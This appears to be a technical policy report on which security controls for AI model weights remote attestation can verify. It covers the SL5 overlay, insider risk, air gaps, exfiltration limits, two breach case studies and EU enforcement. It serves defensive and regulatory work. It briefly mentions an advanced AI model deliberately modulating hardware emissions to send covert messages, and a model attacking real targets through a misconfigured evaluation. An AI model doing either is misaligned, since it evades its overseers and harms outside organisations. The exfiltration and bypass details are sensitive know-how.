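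Version 0.1, from March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for a particular use. This one contains 43 controls in ten families and describes an SL5 Network with no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the models that need the most protection are held in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that can each fill many racks. The enclaves in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design are single TEEs. All the equipment stands in Red Zones, which must meet standards based on the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

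Thiergart and colleagues do not classify the controls by how an outsider could verify them, so the classification below is this report's own. It assumes that signatures are genuine and that the hardware has every feature the draft specifies, although current accelerators lack some of them.

| Family (number of controls) | Example | By attestation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management (1) | Only listed software runs in a Weight Enclave | Shown | The measurement covers the program that enforces the list |
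| Identification and authentication (1) | Accelerators prove their identity before they exchange data | Shown | The signed report and its certificate are the proof |
| Access control (4) | Two people authorise operations on the weights | Partly shown | The measurement covers the program that asks for two approvals, but not the people |
| System and communications protection (11) | Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave | Partly shown | Some devices can report their settings, but not where their cables lead |
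| System and information integrity (5) | Software screens incoming data for attacks on AI models | Partly shown | A report can identify the screening program, but not how many attacks it misses |
| Supply chain risk management (9) | The developer keeps out counterfeit components | Partly shown | A certificate helps to identify a genuine chip, but not a hidden circuit inside it |
| System and services acquisition (5) | Contracts with chip makers specify security features | Not shown | Contracts are not part of a server's software |
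| Physical and environmental protection (3) | People enter through two interlocking doors | Not shown | Servers do not measure the building |
| Personnel security (3) | The developer screens staff before giving them access | Not shown | A record of screening does not show how thorough it was |
| Program management (1) | A team from several departments handles insider threats | Not shown | Its work consists of human judgement |

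The families marked "partly shown" contain 29 of the 43 controls, which makes attestation look more useful than it is. Attestation could largely establish only about seven of the individual controls. These are the list of permitted software and six features of the accelerator itself: its identity, protected key storage, memory isolation, verified start-up, protected firmware and blocking of unsigned code. Another reviewer might count five or ten.

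The draft also uses attestation as a control in its own right. It asks developers to verify accelerators' attestation continuously and keep tamper-evident logs of the results. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a developer should test a sample to confirm that they produce valid proofs and reject unsigned code. A regulator could ask for the results of those tests, which provide evidence that a quote alone does not.

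The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 requires. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as measures for buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave most everyday procedures to existing US government baselines, so a complete list would probably contain an even larger share of requirements that attestation cannot verify.

### Two approvals may come from one person

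The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Suppose a key service releases a model for copying only after it receives valid signatures from two different employees' keys. Attestation can show that the service enforced this rule, and its log can show whose keys signed. The log would look the same in all of these cases:

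- both employees examined the request and agreed with it;
- one employee borrowed the other's security key and PIN;
- a manager told a junior colleague to approve;
- a foreign intelligence service had recruited both employees;
- one employee approved 40 requests before lunch without reading them.

The value of a second approval depends on the two approvers acting independently. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of helping a thief, the chance that both would help is 1 in 10,000. If one in ten corrupt employees could also bribe or pressure the other approver, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. The regulator cannot tell from the server's measurements which figure is closer to the truth.

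Software can make some of this harder. A fingerprint reader on the security key would prevent most borrowing, but it would not help an employee acting under threat. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce collusion, and a measured program could enforce the rotation. The regulator could also search the log for odd patterns, such as two approvals four seconds apart at 3 a.m., but someone would have to interview the employees separately to find out why the patterns occurred.

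These limits matter most for the administrators of the key service, whose power over the weights an earlier section described.

### Vetting and recruitment

The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and candidates for the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

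A measured program could enforce part of this, for example by refusing access to anyone whose screening record is more than 13 months old or lacks a valid signature from the personnel department. The regulator would then know that a recent record existed, but not whether the screener had called the references or believed an implausible answer. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an employee a month after the screening, the program would still accept the employee's record for another year.

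The screening itself may also be too weak. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited because a company can use only sources it may lawfully access. They leave open whether SL5 requires government help. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) calls ordinary security clearances an unlikely solution. She considers the US process too slow for the AI industry and points out that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. In her view, the strict separation of information typical of government programmes would also reduce developers' productivity too much. These are her own assessments from working with the companies, and she describes some of them as informal.

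The draft calls for monitoring staff after they are hired, with more intensive monitoring at higher levels. NIST notes that some insiders show warning signs before they commit a crime, such as ongoing disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues. A manager might notice these signs, but they do not appear in a quote. The law may also limit how closely a developer can monitor its staff. The draft lists monitoring in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, among its open questions.

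### What a switch cannot report

A network switch with a TPM can attest its firmware, and its settings too if the manufacturer has set it up to measure them. A report could show that port 12 is off, but not that a technician had moved the cable from port 12 to port 14 or connected two servers directly so that their traffic bypassed the switch.

Someone could create an undeclared link by plugging a thumb-sized mobile modem into a server and sending data over the telephone network. A measured kernel that rejects unknown USB devices would block this on an attested server, but the modem could still be plugged into an unlisted machine on the same network.

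Data can also leave without any link, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a nearby attacker may be able to recover information from. The draft requires shielded rooms and filtered power supplies, and it adds shielded racks for machines that process protected models. The racks should weaken signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages.

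A shielded rack with a damaged door seal would produce the same attestation quote as one with an intact seal. To check the shielding, an inspector has to transmit a known signal on one side and measure how much of it reaches the other.

### Checking the air gap

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a protected network and the outside. The draft still allows cables to leave the building, because the SL5 Network can include several sites. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers. If one device has a flaw, the other should still protect the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would stop the most capable states.

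The encryption devices might be able to attest their firmware, but the air gap is a claim that no other connection exists. An inspector could test it in several ways:

- follow every cable that passes through the walls and compare it with the plans;
- open a sample of racks and look for modems, wireless cards and unexplained cables;
- scan the rooms for radio transmissions while the machines are running;
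- try to contact an outside test server from inside the network.

Each of these checks can reveal a connection, but none can prove that there isn't one. They also cover only the day they are done, so the regulator would have to repeat them with little warning.

An air gap makes remote attestation more awkward because the regulator cannot send a nonce over the internet. Someone has to carry the nonce in and the quotes out, or the verifier has to work inside the Red Zone. If the nonce goes in on Monday morning and the quotes come out on Wednesday morning, the regulator knows only that the servers signed at some point during those two days.

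For a regulator, the draft's weakest point is who approves the building. Under the US rules it adapts, a government official accredits such rooms. The draft gives this role to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, and lists as an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance. A regulator should not rely on this approval, because it would be taking the developer's word for the safeguards that attestation cannot check. An independent inspector could instead approve the building and test it in operation. For example, the US rules give guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is stored in the open, and an inspector can set off the alarm and time the response.

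### Checking the outbound limit

Weight Enclaves also need a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit should make it impractically slow to steal a model even if nobody notices the theft. The draft does not specify a number because the right limit depends on the model's size.

For a 2-terabyte model, a developer might want a theft to take at least five years:

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^8 seconds) = about 12,700 bytes per second

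A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so this would allow about 3,200 tokens per second across all users. That might be enough for an internal research team but not for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need 15 months to steal them instead of five years. If the developer kept the same model in five Weight Enclaves, a thief with access to all of them could take a different fifth of the compressed weights from each and finish in three months. A regulator should therefore add up the limits for every enclave that holds the same model.

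Because hardware enforces the limit, the regulator needs to test it. NIST's text for this control already requires the organisation to conduct exfiltration tests (attempts to get data out). An inspector could place a 1-gigabyte file of random data in the enclave and send it out as fast as possible while an independent meter outside counted the bytes. At 12,700 bytes per second, the transfer should take about 22 hours. Network taps like those in the previous section could keep counting after the inspector left.

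The test covers only the cables that the inspector knows about. The draft also permits a much faster route, encrypted disks, because developers have to move larger amounts of data between enclaves. A courier with one disk could carry in an afternoon what the cable would carry in five years. To control this route, the developer needs to number and seal the disks and store the decryption keys separately, and someone has to count the disks at both ends.

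### What attested logs can date

Procedures leave some traces in software, and attestation can make those traces difficult to alter afterwards. Suppose a key service signs a digest of its log every day at noon. If an entry removing an employee's access is missing from the log covered by the 3 March digest but present in the log covered by the 4 March digest, the service must have added it between the two signings. The developer cannot later backdate the removal to 1 March, because the log up to 3 March would no longer match the signed digest.

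The digest does not show when the employee left the company. If the personnel department reported the departure a week late, the removal would look prompt in the log even though it came a week late. The regulator can discover the delay by comparing the log with payroll records.

The same distinction applies to other procedures:

| Procedure | What attested logs can date | What they leave open | How to check the rest |
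|---|---|---|---|
| Staff departures | When the system stopped accepting an employee's key | Whether the employee knew a shared password or kept a copy | Payroll records, exit interviews and a search of returned devices |
| Incident response | When an alert appeared and when someone cut off access | Whether staff would recognise an unfamiliar attack | Unannounced exercises |
| Key ceremonies | When a device created the key, and with which software | Who was in the room and whether anyone copied a part of the key | Independent witnesses and video |
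| Patching | When each server first reported the new version | Devices that do not attest, and flaws that nobody has noticed | Inventories and vulnerability scans |

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which several people create a master key or restore it from the parts they each keep. A device could attest that it required three of five smart cards to restore the key, but it would produce the same evidence if one executive held three of the cards.

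Attestation is most useful for measuring patching speed, because the quotes contain the software version. Suppose a supplier releases a security fix on 3 March. Daily quotes show ten storage servers with the fix on 5 March and the remaining two on 20 March. The average delay is 4.5 days, which might satisfy a regulator who saw only that figure. The individual quotes show that two servers remained exposed for 17 days, but not whether the developer had a good reason for the delay, such as a fault in the update.

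Incident response depends most heavily on people. A log may show that an alert appeared at 2:10 a.m. and that someone cut off access at 9:40, but not why this took seven and a half hours. Perhaps the engineer on duty didn't understand the alert, or understood it but lacked the authority to stop an expensive training run. An exercise can reveal either problem before a real attack does, though staff may behave differently if they guess it is an exercise.

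### Linwei Ding at Google

A valid attestation would not have revealed what went wrong in the best-known theft of AI secrets from an American developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to spring 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists more than 2,000 pages that he took, covering Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates them and a custom network card. It does not list model weights.

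The legal outcome is still open. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

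Google already had many of the usual controls. It authenticated every device on its network, required a second factor at login and logged file transfers, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. It also had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information leaving the company. The original indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises, alleges that Ding avoided this software by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading the PDFs.

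The laptop belonged to Google, Ding had permission to read confidential files, and Apple Notes is an ordinary program. If the laptop had attested its software, the report would probably have matched the reference values throughout. It might also have confirmed that the data loss prevention software was running. A stricter rule that blocked every upload to a personal account could have closed this route, and attestation could have shown that the rule was in force, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

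Logs recorded the uploads, but Google found them only after it learned, on 29 December 2023, that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at a conference in Beijing. According to Newser's *Feds*, staff then searched his network history, 19 months after the first upload. Attestation could have helped to show that the logs were unaltered, but Google's problem was that nobody had recognised what they contained.

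Google's door records were misleading too. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment's allegation that another employee scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 while Ding was in China. The badge was genuine, so even a perfectly secure reader would have accepted all three scans. Google discovered the deception from surveillance footage. The entrances specified in the SL5 draft would have made it harder, because they require a second form of authentication and detect people who slip in behind others.

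The draft's outbound limit would have done little here. If the 2,000 pages took up 20 megabytes, they would pass through the 12,700-byte-per-second link in about 26 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only when the protected files are much larger than the data that legitimately leaves. Model weights meet that condition, but a document explaining how to train a similar model could be very small.

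### Microsoft's stolen signing key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key is a closer parallel to the theft of weights, because whoever copies either file can use it elsewhere. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to China read email from 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The group used the stolen key to sign false login tokens, small files that an email server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in.

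The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, describes several separate faults. Attestation could have revealed some of them:

| Fault | Would a valid attestation have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023 | Yes, if the key system had attested each key's age and a verifier had checked it |
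| The hackers had a copy of the key | No, because a copy elsewhere does not change the original system |
| Email servers accepted a key for consumer accounts as proof of identity for business accounts | No, because the flaw was in Microsoft's own approved software |
| In 2021 an engineer from a newly acquired company connected a compromised device to Microsoft's network | Possibly, if the hackers had changed software that the device measured |

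The old key is the strongest example in favour of attestation. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A regulator that received an attested list of keys and their creation dates could have asked about this one two years before the attack, but the list would have been useful only if someone had already set a maximum key age.

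The board never learned how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider copied the key when Microsoft created it. Most would have been much less plausible if Microsoft had kept the key in a system like the key service described earlier, which generates its own key and cannot export it.

The case also shows that short log retention can leave the start of an intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated the start to 15 May 2023, but the board heard that it might have been earlier, because logs normally went back only 30 days. A signed digest can prove that the surviving entries are authentic, but it cannot restore deleted ones. A regulator that wants to date events from logs should therefore also specify how long the developer must keep them.

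The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using a more detailed log that it had paid extra for and an alert that its own staff had written. After interviewing 20 organisations, the board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. A company's written account can also mislead. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that a public explanation of the theft was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024.

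### A misconfigured AI evaluation

Suppose a developer tests an AI model's hacking skills on practice targets, but a mistake leaves the test machines connected to the internet. The model might then attack real organisations.

The security of a storage system depends on a similar claim, namely that its machines cannot reach the outside world except in approved ways. Whether attestation would show the fault depends on where the mistake is:

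| Possible location of the mistake | What attestation would show |
|---|---|
| A setting in the approved system image | A match, because the developer approved the wrong setting |
| A setting that someone changed after approval, in a measured file | A mismatch |
| A firewall or cloud account outside the measured system | A match |
| The instructions that tell the model which targets it can attack | A match, unless the measurement includes them |

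Only one of the four would trigger an alarm. A direct test would be more likely to find such a mistake. Before each evaluation, a harmless program could try to contact outside addresses by every available route, including web connections, name lookups and software libraries. If any attempt succeeded unexpectedly, the evaluation would not start. Attestation could then show that this program had run and that the measured settings had not changed since. Attestation would not reveal whether someone later changed a firewall rule on another device, so the program would have to keep running throughout the evaluation.

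## How much can be proved without revealing the configuration?

A developer can prove specific claims about its servers without revealing their configuration to the regulator. But someone still has to examine the configuration, or write a program that does, and the regulator has to trust that person or program. The four main options are an independent verifier, a certified property, a zero-knowledge proof, and an audit program inside a TEE.

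### What a log reveals and a pass leaves out

Anyone can identify public software from its hash by hashing known releases and looking for a match. Suppose a thief obtains a storage server's file log with 3,000 entries. The thief can download past releases of common Linux packages, hash their files and compare the results with the log. File names make this even easier. The thief might soon learn that the server uses an encryption library with a published flaw. George (2021), in *Privacy preserving remote attestation protocol*, notes that ordinary attestation exposes the names and hashes of all running software to the remote party.

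*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) warned that exact configuration data makes attacks much easier, because the attacker no longer has to analyse the machine. Reference values carry a similar risk, since they list the software that the developer's servers are supposed to run. Hashes of the developer's unpublished programs are safer, because an attacker has nothing to compare them with. But an attacker can work out the contents of a short settings file from its hash by trying every possible version. If the file contains only a port number and one yes-or-no option, there are about 131,000 versions, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second.

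A bare "pass" avoids these leaks but gives the regulator no way to tell whether the verifier used last year's list of flaws, skipped a directory or accepted two exceptions.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that public agencies using AI to help score grant applications attach a signed, timestamped record to each score. The record includes hashes of the application and a measurement of the model and scoring rules. An appeals body can then check which model scored which application without seeing the model.

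A server check could produce a similar record, with the date, the number of servers and exceptions, and hashes of the evidence and the policy. If the regulator later doubted a result, it could demand the evidence and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The record would still not show that the verdict was right. Bicakci acknowledges the same limit for grant scores.

### An independent verifier

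The simplest method is the passport model described earlier, in which the regulator sees only the verifier's result. For example, a laboratory could examine the logs of a developer's 12 storage servers and send the regulator one signed page.

The laboratory sees everything, so a thief could learn the configuration by breaking in or bribing its staff. The laboratory can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the logs there. The regulator also has to trust the laboratory's competence and honesty. It can test competence by secretly including evidence from a server with a known flaw. It can also have a second laboratory repeat a random tenth of the checks, but each additional laboratory sees part of the configuration.

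The laboratory can let the developer disclose single entries later by building a Merkle tree. It combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until one root hash remains, much as dm-verity does with disk blocks, and signs the root. If the regulator asks about one of the 3,000 entries, the developer shows that entry and at most 12 hashes, and the regulator recomputes the root. The other entries stay hidden if the laboratory added a secret random number to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could identify a neighbouring entry by looking up its hash.

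### Certifying a property instead of a hash

Sadeghi and Stüble were mainly worried about consumers. They feared that a film distributor, for example, could use attestation to turn away anyone who ran Linux. They argued that instead of the exact configuration, the distributor needs to know only whether the computer has a certain property, such as keeping programs strictly separate, which many configurations can share.

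It is difficult, perhaps impossible, for a chip to work out such a property by itself. In property-based attestation, a trusted certifier therefore does the work in advance:

1. The certifier examines a configuration and signs a certificate that links its measurement to a property.
2. The regulator asks the server to prove that property, sends a nonce and specifies which certifier it accepts.
3. A trusted component in the server compares the server's real measurement with the one in the certificate.
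4. If they match, the component signs the property and the nonce. The measurement never leaves the server.

The certifier learns less than the laboratory does, because it examines each configuration once and does not need to know which servers use it. But standard TPMs cannot perform the third step. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested extending the chip or using a software service, which would have to run on a very small, secure operating system. They considered ordinary operating systems of the time unsuitable because of design flaws and many errors.

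They also described a version with group signatures. The property has one public key, and each approved configuration has its own private key. The regulator can check a signature but cannot tell which configuration produced it. In a dispute, a designated party can identify the configuration. That party could be a court, which would give the regulator a way to question a suspicious result.

The method works better for properties that depend mostly on the system itself, such as whether it keeps programs separate, than for those that can change at any time, such as whether it has a known flaw. Certificates stating that a system has no known flaw therefore need expiry dates or revocation, like the software approvals described earlier. Sadeghi and Stüble found short validity periods unsatisfying, and revocation would need further support from the TPM.

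*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea into a detailed protocol. But Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that such a certificate proves only that the certifier signed it, not that the certifier inspected anything.

### Proving that a hidden measurement is on a list

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Sadeghi and Stüble outlined how a server could use one. The certifier publishes a list of configurations that have the required property. The server obtains an ordinary TPM quote, keeps it secret and proves three things about it:

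- a genuine TPM signed the quote;
- the quote contains the regulator's nonce;
- the measurement in the quote is on the list.

The regulator doesn't have to trust the software that constructs the proof, because a false statement would fail the check. Only the developer has to trust that software, since it handles the secret quote. The list of measurements can be long. If the certifier arranges a million of them in a Merkle tree, the proof involves a path of only 20 hashes, which also stays hidden.

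How much the proof hides depends on the number of configurations on the list. If there are 40, anyone who obtains the proof learns that the server runs one of them, and if there is only one, the proof hides nothing. Revocation can also leak information. Suppose the certifier removes version 8 on Tuesday, and a server that passed on Monday fails on Wednesday. Anyone who sees both results can guess that the server was running version 8.

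Recent designs show that such proofs can be fast. In *From Interaction to Independence* (Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2024), a device's manufacturer calculates the correct responses to future challenges and commits to them in a Merkle tree. The device later proves that it knows the correct response, and anyone can check the proof without reference values.

*PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) also hides which device is responding and can combine the proofs of a whole group. The combined proof reveals only that every device passed and how many there were. In the paper's tests, a laptop took 305 milliseconds to produce one device's proof. In a second implementation, combining proofs took 356 milliseconds after two seconds of preparation, and checking the result took 2.7 milliseconds.

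A regulator could therefore receive one short proof for all 12 storage servers. But these designs are meant for devices whose manufacturer knows their correct state. In PIRANHAS, the manufacturer also generates the devices' secret keys. If the developer took the manufacturer's place, it could produce valid proofs for servers in any state, so an independent party would have to set up each server and probably repeat part of the work after every update.

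Zero-knowledge proofs also require more computation as the statement gets more complicated. Checking whether a configuration is on a list is simple, but Imamura considers the proofs impractical for compiling software or for fuzzing, which means testing a program with many unusual inputs. Someone therefore still has to examine each configuration by other means before adding it to the list.

### Why anonymous attestation does not help

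Many TPMs support direct anonymous attestation, which hides the identity of the device but not its configuration. An issuer checks a TPM and gives it a credential. The TPM can then sign a quote to show that it is a genuine TPM without revealing which one. The quote still describes the software in the same detail as an ordinary quote. Sadeghi and Stüble call this kind of anonymity "completely orthogonal" to their goals.

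Hiding which server produced a signature does not protect the software versions that the developer wants to keep secret. The regulator also needs to know that 12 different servers responded. If it could not link signatures to one another, a single well-maintained server could respond 12 times undetected.

Direct anonymous attestation can make signatures linkable if both sides agree. PIRANHAS also makes responses linkable, using a tag calculated from the challenge. A device that responds twice to one challenge produces the same tag both times, but its tags for different challenges have no visible connection.

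### The auditor's program inside a TEE

The other methods all need a person or organisation to see the configuration. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let a program do the examining. They wanted to test AI models when the developer will not hand over the weights and the auditor will not reveal the test questions, which a developer could use to cheat. Their protocol works like this:

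1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and its data.
2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair, and attests to the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test program and data.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model's code and the test program from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
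5. The program returns one overall result. The TEE signs an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, program and data, publishes both in a transparency log and shuts down.

Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that took the test.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's servers. The enclaves had little memory and could not use a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, XSum has documents to summarize, and ToxicChat contains messages that may provoke toxic answers.

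| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, model less compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave barely changed the scores. The lower MMLU and XSum scores compared with the GPU came mainly from compression and different settings.

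Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by their own figures that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. They expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the Blackwell tests described earlier suggest that it could be much smaller.

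Even with the slow version, generating 500 answers of 100 tokens each for a short test would take only about seven and a half hours and cost about $3.

### From model benchmarks to server settings

Schnabl and colleagues tested how a model behaves, not whether a server has secure settings. A configuration check could use a similar protocol with different inputs:

| | Model benchmark | Configuration check |
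|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | Model weights | TPM quotes, event logs and settings files |
| What the auditor supplies | A test program and secret questions | A public checking program and a dated list of known flaws |
| Main work | Generating text | Checking signatures and comparing hashes |
| When the result becomes outdated | When the model changes | When a server changes or someone publishes a new flaw |

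The reported overhead does not apply to this kind of check. For twelve servers with 3,000 log entries each, the program would compare 36,000 hashes, which an ordinary processor can do in less than a second.

Verifying the inputs is the harder part. A TEE can hash a model directly, but it can check the servers only through records that the developer supplies. The program must therefore verify each quote's signature, nonce and chip identity, then replay each log. Otherwise, the developer could give it 12 invented logs.

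A list of published flaws also doesn't cover the developer's own storage program. A proposal by Imamura, who works for a Japanese confidential computing company, could help. One program inside a TEE tests the secret source code, another compiles it, and both sign the hash of the source. The verifier can then trace a running server's measurement to the test results without seeing the code or needing a reproducible build. So far, Imamura has prototyped the testing half, which scans Python scripts for security problems inside an Intel enclave.

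A developer could still run several checks and submit only the best result. Imamura therefore advises whoever relies on the results to specify exactly which checks it requires. A regulator should also set the time of the check and supply a fresh nonce, so that the developer cannot wait until the result would be favorable.

If the TEE is at the developer's site, the developer could open the machine and forge the verdict with an attack like TEE.fail. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted logs to another company, which could read them if it broke the TEE. A sealed machine at the developer's site, installed in front of an inspector, might be an acceptable compromise.

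Enough accurate answers can reveal a configuration. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a regulator that could change the program every day might work out the exact version of every component. The developer should be able to read each program before it runs, and the two sides should agree on a limit on the number of questions.

### One claim, four methods

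To prove that no storage server runs software with a known critical flaw, the developer would first have to define "known" and "critical". "Known" could mean listed in a named public database on the day of the check. "Critical" is harder to define. Counting only flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 would be a poor test, since a server open to the Fabricked attack would pass. The check should also treat any unrecognised hash as a failure, since no database can link it to a flaw.

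All four methods depend on a complete list of storage servers and on genuine evidence from their hardware. They differ in these respects:

| Method | What the regulator learns | What leaks, and to whom | Who else could deceive the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | A verdict, with as much explanation as the two sides have agreed | The full logs, to the verifier | A careless, bribed or infiltrated verifier |
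| Property-based attestation | That each server's configuration has a valid certificate | Each configuration, to the certifier | A certifier that did not inspect the configuration or failed to revoke an outdated certificate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That each server's measurement is on the approved list | Each configuration, to whoever compiles the list; the list itself, if it is public | Whoever compiles the list |
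| Checking program in a TEE | The verdict of a program that the regulator has approved | The verdict, and whatever repeated questions reveal | Anyone who can break the TEE, or a programmer who made a mistake |

Zero-knowledge proofs have the strongest mathematical basis but solve a fairly small part of this problem. They hide the configuration from the regulator, while the organisation that compiles the list still has to see it. Only the checking program avoids showing the configuration to any person, but it relies on hardware that the developer may be able to attack.

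An independent laboratory is probably the best place to start. It needs no new technology and can judge unclear cases, such as a library with a known flaw in a function that the server never uses, which a program would simply report as a failure. Once the laboratory knows which checks are useful, a TEE could run them every day, and the laboratory could return a few times a year to examine the exceptions. The next section covers whether a regulator could license such laboratories.

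The regulator should receive the results privately. Schnabl and colleagues publish theirs, which suits a benchmark score. But if a failure on this claim were public, thieves would learn that at least one storage server has a critical flaw listed in a public database. The developer could immediately publish a hash of the result combined with a random number, so that nobody could guess the verdict, and reveal the result after fixing the server.

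## What could a regulator do with this evidence today?

A regulator can already ask a developer for attestation evidence, and the European Commission has the clearest power to do so. But the AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require developers to produce it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest, listing attested trusted execution environments among its measures for protecting model weights. Casino regulators and US election officials have compared software hashes for years, and two of their failures show why it matters who controls the checking tool.

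### What the EU requires for model weights

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. An explanatory recital mentions model theft and suggests securing weights and servers. The Act does not define "adequate" or mention attestation or confidential computing.

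The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. A developer that signs its chapter on safety and security commits to setting a security goal, which names the attackers its defences should withstand. These include at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal, and several of them concern unreleased weights:

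| Measure in the appendix | What attestation could add |
|---|---|
| An internal register of all devices and locations that store the weights | Evidence about the software on each listed device |
| Encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a TPM | Evidence that a genuine TPM holds the key |
| Decryption only into temporary memory | The measurement of the program that decrypts the weights |
| Confidential computing in attested TEEs, "as appropriate" | The TEE's own report |
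| Restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections | Nothing |

The register could be the most useful item for a regulator because it gives a starting figure for coverage, although the developer still compiles it.

Under the code, a signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, or it can cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that confidential computing does not suit its systems. The commitment also exempts models no more capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

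Signing is voluntary, but signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A developer that does not sign has to show by other means that its security is adequate, and attestation results could be part of that evidence. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

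### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it used them that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed the first information requests in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that, according to a spokesman, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right for the first batch because Borak had reported it three days earlier.

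Most of these companies seem to have received questions about copyright and training data. A separate set of questions covered safety and security, and the Commission did not publish the number of recipients. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed in October that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

The security questions come close to attestation. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked for evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and of safeguards for the physical infrastructure. The summary does not mention attestation.

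A request under Article 91 can cover existing documentation and any additional information needed to show compliance. For a developer that already uses attested key release, the Commission could ask for:

- the register of devices and locations that store weights, as of a stated date;
- the policy that decides which machines receive the decryption key;
- a signed verification result for each of those machines, made after the Commission supplied a nonce;
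- all failed checks and exceptions from the past 90 days;
- the name of the verifier and of whoever pays it.

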